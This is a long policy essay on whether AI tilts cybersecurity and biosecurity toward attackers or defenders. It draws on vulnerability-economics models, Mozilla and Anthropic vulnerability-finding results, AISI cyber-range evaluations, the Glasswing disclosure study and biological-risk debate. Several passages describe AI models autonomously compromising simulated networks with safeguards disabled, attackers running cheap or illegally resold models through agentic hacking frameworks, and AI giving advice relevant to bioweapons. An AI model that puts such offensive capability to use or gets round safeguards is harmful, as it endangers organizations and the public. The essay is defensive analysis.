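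With a force of 1, the attacker sends everyone to one point and meets only a tenth of the defenders. With a force of 5, the defender has enough troops at every point to stop even the densest possible attack.

The model assumes that every point is equally easy to defend and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the assumptions one at a time and found that reasonable changes did not remove the pattern. A much more detailed 1991 model, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern.

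They illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own on five beaches. If both sides had had far more troops, Germany could have guarded every plausible site better, whereas at least one Allied beach was already congested. This reading is plausible, but it interprets a single battle and does not test the model.

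### A hundred flaws

In the software model, the attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found. If a program has N flaws and each side's effort equals the number it expects to find, the attacker alone will hold

E[S] = A · (N − D)/N

of them, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds each one with probability p. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers can use 100p(1 − p) flaws. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, attackers can use 100p(1 − fp).

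| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the tools start to help defenders when p, the share of all flaws that each side finds, reaches 1/(2f). This never happens if f is half or less. Times Leader reported a fix rate of 26 percent for flaws already under attack. If defenders fixed only that share of all the flaws they found, better search tools for both sides would only help attackers.

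Finding nearly all the flaws may not be enough either. If each side finds 99 percent of the flaws and defenders fix all they find, attackers still have one unfixed flaw on average and a 63 percent chance of having at least one. But a single flaw often gives an attacker only limited access. Firefox, for example, isolates each website in its own process, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the barrier around that process.

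Defenders do better than the table suggests if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 flaws, and defenders find 80 percent of the ones that attackers find. Attackers then have 10 flaws that defenders missed, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this overlap may grow as people rely on highly optimized tools. OpenAI and Wiz, for example, independently found the same serious PHP flaws.

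Greater resources also help defenders. If defenders find and fix 90 percent of the flaws and attackers independently find 50 percent, about 5 percent are left for attackers to exploit. The larger budgets of lawful organizations could therefore take them past the turning point.

### New code

Real programs keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose programmers add n flaws a year, attackers find unfixed flaws at a rate b, and defenders find and fix them at a rate d. In the long run, n/(b + d) flaws remain unknown to both sides, and attackers alone hold

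K = n·b / (d·(b + d))

flaws. The numbers below are again invented.

| | New flaws per year (n) | Attackers' rate (b) | Defenders' rate (d) | Flaws attackers hold (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both sides ten times as fast | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Only attackers ten times as fast | 20 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| Both sides ten times as fast, ten times as many new flaws | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

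If programmers add flaws at a steady rate, an equal speed-up for attackers and defenders helps defenders in the long run, because each new flaw survives for less time. The benefit disappears if repairs stay slow or if AI-written code adds flaws as fast as AI removes them. AI tools already lead programmers to change far more lines of code, so the effect on defenders depends on whether the new code has fewer flaws per line than the old code.

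### The old dispute over whether flaws run out

Security researchers argued about whether software flaws run out long before AI could search for them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (a 2004 conference paper and 2005 journal article), Rescorla looked for signs that programs became safer as people found and fixed their flaws. He examined public reports of flaws in versions of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. None of the four showed a clear decline in the rate at which people found flaws. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

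If the supply is very large, a flaw that one person finds and keeps secret may never trouble anyone, while announcing it tells every attacker where to look. Rescorla calculated that disclosure reduces the cost of intrusions only if

p_r · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p_r is the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, C_priv is the damage from secret use before disclosure and C_pub is the damage from attacks after it. If secret use did a quarter as much damage as public attacks, p_r would have to exceed 80 percent.

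Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of vulnerability discovery. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, went further and took his analysis to mean that the supply of vulnerabilities was "practically inexhaustible". If so, nobody could make a program more secure after its release.

Critics doubted that people search independently. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, one said that in his experience different people tended to find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) replied that it was an open question how often this happens. If AI leads many people to search with similar models, a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret, which weakens his case against disclosure.

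Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla with better data on a single system. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each reported flaw through the source code to find when it first appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68 percent of them by the end.

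But progress was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws, and depletion began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

Reports of flaws can also fall because people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people searched, for how long or how skillfully. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which develops Firefox, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Counts of fixes may therefore reflect staffing as much as how many flaws remain.

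Later work mostly supported Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. If Rescorla thought that fixing flaws achieved nothing, he was probably wrong about well-maintained software. But if new code is no safer, it will keep adding flaws even after the old ones are fixed.

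### Firefox in 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who suggested that people will eventually be able to find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software. In April 2026, Mozilla claimed that this was close to happening.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had identified. An earlier search with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

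Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite." Its engineers had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and Mythos could not. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla argues that cheap, expert-level searching erodes that advantage. Mozilla doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaws, because Mythos found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found and because its programmers build Firefox in modules that people can understand.

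Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that were 15 and 20 years old, and another in code that researchers had already tested extensively. These examples show that earlier searches had missed flaws, even in a browser with a skilled security team, and that AI can now find some of them.

People have kept finding flaws since then. In late October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws found with the help of OpenAI's tools, as TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The two counts may overlap, and some of the flaws may be in code written after April.

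These finds are consistent with Mozilla's claim that flaws are finite, because a finite number can be large. Freedom to Tinker suggested a rule of thumb of one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines of code, so a program of 30 million lines would have 10,000. But fixes jumped from 22 to 271 with a better model, so a model that stops finding flaws may have reached the limit of its own ability rather than found them all.

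Comparing independent searches would be a better test. Suppose model A finds 200 flaws, and model B searches the same code and finds 100, including 80 that A also found. A has then probably found about 80 percent of the total, or 200 of about 250. That total would be too low if both models missed the same difficult flaws. OpenAI's count of 81 covers only new finds, so it can't be used for this calculation.

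Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code could grow beyond what people can understand, and that flaws might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve. That would remove its main reason for expecting the supply of flaws to run out.

Firefox also has more people to fix bugs than most open-source projects. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says executives at large technology companies expect to reassign thousands of engineers to similar work for months. Holley warns that many open-source maintainers have neither access to the models nor the capacity to deal with what the models find. Checking reports also takes time. Mozilla says that until early 2026, AI-generated reports to open-source projects were mostly plausible but wrong, and took little effort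 to produce but a lot to check.

Mozilla's experience is therefore strong evidence that AI lets defenders find flaws in a large program with much less effort, but only weak evidence that they can exhaust those flaws. A volunteer project that can't keep up with reports of flaws may be closer to the table's column where defenders fix a tenth of what they find.

### Where attacks do not run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

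- an attack fails at any point that the defender has fully covered;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at lower levels of investment, the attacker can find points with too little cover;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the condition that defenders can cover every point. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

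E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Suppose P is 80 percent, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles then produce 0.4 hits on average, and the ship has a 66 percent chance of escaping untouched. If both sides fire ten times as many, the average rises to 4 hits and the chance of escape falls below 2 percent.

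To get the average back down to 0.4, the defender would need between three and four interceptors per missile instead of two. If there were enough interceptors to stop every missile, they would form a wall around the ship, and the formula would no longer apply. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. A ship can also carry only a limited number. They expect larger numbers of missiles on both sides to favor the attacker throughout.

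Swarms of defensive drones might be able to cover every approach. Unlike interceptor missiles, drones could hover in one area, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favor defense. The analysis would matter less if guns did most of the defending. Even if very large swarms do favor defense, there might first be a period in which growing swarms help attackers.

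Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research, but their conditions suggest a difficulty for defenders. A vaccine usually protects against particular diseases or strains, and new variants can keep appearing through natural mutation or because someone makes them, so defenders have no fixed list of threats to work through. New code causes a similar problem in software, but a software company can choose to add less of it, and nobody can limit new variants of pathogens that way.

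Defenders can partly avoid the problem by blocking the route by which diseases spread. Air filtration, for example, protects buildings, and a new variant of an airborne virus doesn't increase the number of buildings that need filters. Filters wouldn't stop diseases that spread through food, water or touch.

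## What has happened in software security

Software is the first field where attackers and defenders both have strong AI. Tests of AI models and reports of real attacks show what attackers have gained, and public records of software vulnerabilities show part of what defenders have gained.

### How quickly AI has become better at attacking

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the trend in AI's attack capability using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon rose from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months overall, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

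The three-hour figure is based on a budget of two million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. With ten million tokens, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress, models using the smaller budget would need about ten months to improve that much, so an attacker using the larger one is in effect about ten months ahead.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a different kind of test, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At the time, no model had completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system.

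In December 2026 AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulation so far. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both models took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

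The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automated defenses, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards.

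Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that the absence of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI called its network hardened too, but some of the usual protections were off, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

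These tests support the view that offense would gain more, at least against unmonitored networks. They measure only offense, because none of them included a defender using the same model to respond.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the AISI results in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He expects openly available models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

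Haigh wrote that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He acknowledged that none of his advice is new.

### Attacks on record

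The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are using what it calls "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, analyze the results and adjust its next attempt. Developers originally made this software for authorized security tests. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that attackers run it with cheap open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

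Some of these attacks have interrupted services or given attackers a foothold for later use. But they exploited known weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, and the tools did not give attackers abilities that ordinary attackers lack. Attacks have become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI makes attacking easier for more people, but not yet that it gives them new kinds of attack.

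The best-known recent case is the November 26, 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and welfare benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution but kept making payments. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee the government was confirming the use of AI. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary automated tools are also fast. The government has not said which tools the attackers used, or whether AI ran the attack or only assisted people.

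Hackers working for governments also use AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations and broken into a few. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

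Official statistics can't yet show how much AI has added to attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, but that year ended just before the rise the NCSC describes.

Finding new flaws is only part of defense. In the same figures, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began through an application open to the internet, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords or tricking people. A company could use AI to find and fix every unknown flaw in its own products and still lose data because an employee gave away a password.

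### What early access did for thirteen companies

The best evidence of what defenders have gained comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, to search their own products and open-source software for flaws. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations. Companies controlled from China could not join because Anthropic had already barred them from all its models.

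*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses this difference in access to estimate what the model added. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared the twelve partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The data come from public catalogs of disclosed vulnerabilities, which record when each one became public and whose product it affects.

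The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other, so anything that affects both equally drops out. Mosk estimates

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β · access + error

where N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products that month. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect for changes common to all of them. Access is 1 once a firm officially has the model and 0 before that, so β measures how much access changed disclosures.

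The estimate for β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the companies with access disclosed roughly 120 percent more vulnerabilities than they would have without it. The main results are below, with the comparison group Mosk used for each.

| Outcome for the companies with access | Before | Estimated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per company per month | 29 | 36 more | Chinese firms |
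| High-impact vulnerabilities per company per month | 14 | 23 more | Chinese firms |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | 1.4% | 0.9 points lower | Chinese firms |
| Number that attackers exploited within three months, all companies together | About 6.5 a month | No significant change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |

Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which can do more damage than the typical one, rose about two and a half times, so the extra disclosures were not mostly minor flaws. The companies also disclosed many more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing checks on what a user is allowed to do. Recognizing these flaws requires some understanding of how the software is supposed to work.

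The companies don't seem to have been clearing a backlog either. The median time between reserving a vulnerability's identifier and publishing its details fell from 75 days to 22, and releasing old reports would have lengthened it. Discoveries by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 per company per month to 32.

But those teams account for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths if Mosk counts flaws that a company disclosed without crediting anyone. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled. Public AI tools, or greater interest in these companies' products, may therefore explain some of the increase.

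### Whether repairs kept up

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. One test uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and logs when it reports each one to the software's maker and when the maker fixes it. Companies with access fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Debian, Red Hat and other distributors of the Linux operating system also kept up, taking a median of one day to pass on a fix.

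These measurements include only flaws that became public. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Repairs may therefore already be the bottleneck for the undisclosed flaws.

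Outside researchers also changed where they searched. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that those who had worked only on the 13 Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. This shift could benefit companies without access. The numbers are small, however. Even researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing companies' code found only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may also have begun before the launch.

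### Whether attackers lost anything

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited probably fell mostly because disclosures rose, rather than because defenders did better. Before the launch, 13 companies had about 29 disclosures each per month, or 377 in total, and attackers exploited about 5 of them within a month of disclosure. If disclosures rose by 120 percent and attackers still exploited 5, the share would fall from 1.4 percent to about 0.6 percent, close to the 0.5 percent that Mosk's estimate implies.

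Mosk also interprets the result as dilution and describes the evidence for the fall as suggestive, not conclusive. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly relative to that for large non-Chinese firms. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the companies, but not a moderate rise or fall.

Encouragingly for defenders, there is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. Attackers can learn about a flaw when it is published, so more than twice as many disclosures could have led to many more attacks. The new flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones according to a scoring system that predicts exploitation, and published code demonstrating how to exploit flaws rose by about two thirds compared with large non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers can pursue only a limited number of flaws and choose the most profitable.

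If defenders were fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first, there would be fewer zero-days. The number in the companies' products has not fallen. Mosk notes that attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days used between April and September before Glasswing began, so any effect would come later. With about four zero-days a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect so soon.

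### How far to trust the estimates

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the United States to receive access. The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name averaged five disclosures a month each before the launch, compared with 29 for each company with access. Chinese rules also require those firms to report flaws to the government within two days and limit what they can share abroad. The method assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing, though the groups can differ in size and follow different rules.

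Mosk's checks support that assumption. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the partners had access, and the analysis finds no effect when the launch date is set to April 2025 instead. Leaving out any one company gives an estimate between 0.69 and 0.87, with 0.86 when Anthropic is left out. Mosk also found no evidence that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the time of the launch.

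The effect is much smaller in the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, at about 40 percent more disclosures. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of those firms may have received access in June. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference. But disclosures at other non-Chinese firms were rising too, and these firms could use public models from Anthropic and OpenAI that Chinese firms could not. The doubling therefore measures the advantage of Mythos over the tools available to Chinese firms, which may be larger than its advantage over the best public models.

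The exploitation results rest on few cases. In one comparison, attackers had exploited 59 vulnerabilities at the companies with access and only eight at the Chinese firms. Attacks on Chinese products also become known much later, a median of 175 days after disclosure.

Mosk finds that well-funded companies that control their own products found far more flaws without becoming measurably slower at fixing them. This supports the view that defense would gain more, at least in one important respect. But he observes software makers' disclosures and fixes, not how many flaws remain or whether customers install the fixes, so his results don't show that people who use those products are safer.

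### Thousands of findings and few recorded fixes

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger's November 2 update. The breakdown below comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

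| Status of Anthropic's findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed, but withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, while duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck analysis, considers this trend damning. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw first.

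If he is right about the cause, the duplicates are partly good news, because other people repaired the flaws. They also suggest that independent searches often find the same flaws, so attackers may find the unfixed ones too.

The ledger's count of 217 fixes understates how many repairs Anthropic's models have made possible. Firefox 150 alone contained more than 217 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found, and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

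But there is a backlog, and Anthropic said in October that one cause was a bottleneck in human validation. It reported finding more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and manually reviewing only about 6,000. It then launched a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and lets the maintainers check the findings themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

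Sending unverified reports moves the work of checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes, nine were awaiting assessment. He had rejected 19 of the other 25, about three quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. By contrast, Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2 percent of its findings are true positives.

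The two rates may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic's staff have not checked every report they send. One project is also too small a sample to judge the whole program. But wrong reports still take maintainers' time, and Anthropic's high overall rate doesn't help a volunteer who receives mostly wrong ones.

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers are using. It therefore has a commercial interest in arguing that most AI discoveries don't matter and that customers need help identifying the few that do. But the ledger figures are Anthropic's own, so the criticism depends more on how to interpret them than on VulnCheck's data. Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the magazine published Poireault's article on November 11.

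### Why both accounts can be true

Mosk and VulnCheck mostly studied different people doing different work. A company such as Microsoft or Apple employs the engineers who wrote its software and can assign someone to repair a flaw its security team finds. It also has tools for testing changes and releases fixes on a regular schedule. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who receives reports from several companies at once and has to decide which ones are real before repairing anything.

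Mosk and VulnCheck also started from different sets of vulnerabilities. Mosk used those that had been made public, usually together with a fix, so his data leaves out flaws still awaiting repair. VulnCheck used everything in the ledger, including flaws that Anthropic had only just reported. The number of published flaws can rise quickly while the number of unpublished ones rises even faster.

The two agree that, as Mosk writes, fixing flaws rather than finding them may become the constraint on defenders. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, which sends maintainers patches as well as reports, is one way AI companies might help. Maintainers had accepted more than two thirds of its patches by late October. They seem willing to make repairs if someone else does much of the work, though people still have to review each patch.

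VulnCheck's count is evidence that research has sped up while repairs have not, which is one premise of the view that offense would gain more. It doesn't show that attackers have benefited, and Garrity found that they had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. Attackers can't use an unfixed flaw that only Anthropic and the software's maintainer know about unless they find it independently or the report leaks.

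### Organizations that patch late

A hospital or small manufacturer may not find or fix vulnerabilities itself, so its security depends largely on how soon it installs other people's fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls organizations that lag on security "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Many have decided, sometimes reasonably, that attackers won't bother with them.

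According to the paper, AI undermines this reasoning by making attacks cheaper. If an attack costs C and succeeds with probability p, a criminal profits on average only if a successful attack is worth more than C/p. Suppose a skilled team charges $20,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in five. A successful attack must then bring in more than $100,000 to be profitable. If AI cuts the cost to $200 at the same success rate, the threshold falls to $1,000, and many small organizations become profitable targets.

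These numbers are invented, although the lower one is in the same range as GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 in the Zero Energy test. A real criminal also has to obtain a model without effective safeguards, collect the money and avoid arrest. The cost of doing these things may not fall as quickly as the cost of breaking in.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also predicts that AI will shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. If so, matching the speed of today's best defenders would not be enough, because the time available to fix flaws would keep shrinking. Many organizations take a month or more to fix a critical flaw, far longer than the NCSC's target of hours.

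More disclosures leave organizations that patch slowly with more unpatched flaws. Suppose companies disclose 10 flaws a month in the products an organization uses, and the organization takes two months to install each fix. At any time, it has 20 publicly known flaws unpatched. If disclosures rise to 22 a month, the same proportional increase that Mosk estimates, it has 44. To get back to 20, it would have to install each fix in about 27 days.

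Disclosing a flaw shows attackers where to look, and a published fix can help them work out how to exploit it, although the software is no worse than before because the flaw was already there. Mosk's results suggest that attackers have so far not exploited most of the additional flaws. If this is because they lack the time or skilled people, cheap AI agents could remove that limit. The NCSC describes attacks that search automatically for known weaknesses, which are an early sign that this may be happening.

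Some old systems can't be patched. ITPro reports that the energy sector still uses equipment that was never meant to connect to the internet. The NCSC advises organizations to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively, but this is much harder to do with equipment that controls a power supply than with a forgotten web server.

Governments can do some of the work for these organizations. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organizations of suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026, and enrollment rose by 52 percent. Britain's Project DROMOS uses advanced AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. But both mainly speed up detection, so somebody still has to fix the problems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI for this too, by strengthening systems in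 advance and automating part of the response to an attack.

In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC called it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. In its 2026 review, it warned that the gap between organizations that use AI for defense and those with weak security was widening. This fits the view that AI does not inherently favor either side, because the same improvement can help a company that finds and fixes its own flaws and harm one that installs fixes two months late. But attackers can choose their targets, and some of the organizations slowest to install fixes run services that others depend on.

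## Biological threats and protections

Many experts think biology favors the attacker, and the stakes are higher than in software because an engineered disease could kill millions of people. The evidence is thinner than in software, however, because no AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, and laws and treaties limit how realistically researchers can test the risk.

### Why biology may favor the attacker

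Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that because pathogens spread by themselves, much of the damage happens before defenders can organize a response, unless they are extremely quick. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defense could keep up if people invest in it properly.

The argument also depends on how few people an attack would need. Amodei thinks the world has been fairly safe because people who could cause a pandemic rarely want to. They have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose. AI could change this by guiding someone with the motive but not the skill through the work, as technical support guides a customer through fixing a computer. Defenders would still need factories, clinics and public cooperation.

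Amodei says he would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the risk that builds up over a few years and across millions of people. In his view, the best objection is that people who want to do harm may not choose a biological attack, because it would be hard to aim, might infect the attacker and could take months of patient work. He considers this weak protection, since only one person has to decide otherwise.

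The argument applies mainly to contagious diseases. Some biological weapons are toxins, which don't pass from person to person, so the number of victims doesn't grow while defenders prepare their response. The argument also mostly concerns what happens after a release, which an attacker must first manage to carry out.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious than Amodei. It finds that AI can give detailed advice relevant to biological weapons, but reports substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to the actual risk. It also describes how hard it is to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, since people can download most of the specialized AI tools trained on biological data. One study it cites judged that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, so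 about one leading tool in seven was both risky and freely available. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 tools.

### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

Skeptics reply that making a pathogen is physical work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing rather than reading. In Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher in Australia, says that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out. The work also requires equipment and materials that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the effect of models such as Claude on today's biological risk relatively limited, according to an American analysis reported in enikos.gr's *New York Times: Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων*. The analysis adds that this could change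 as models built for biological research improve.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think people rely too heavily on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience would stop someone from attempting the hardest projects but not necessarily the easiest. Laboratory automation could weaken the barrier further, because people would do less of the work by hand.

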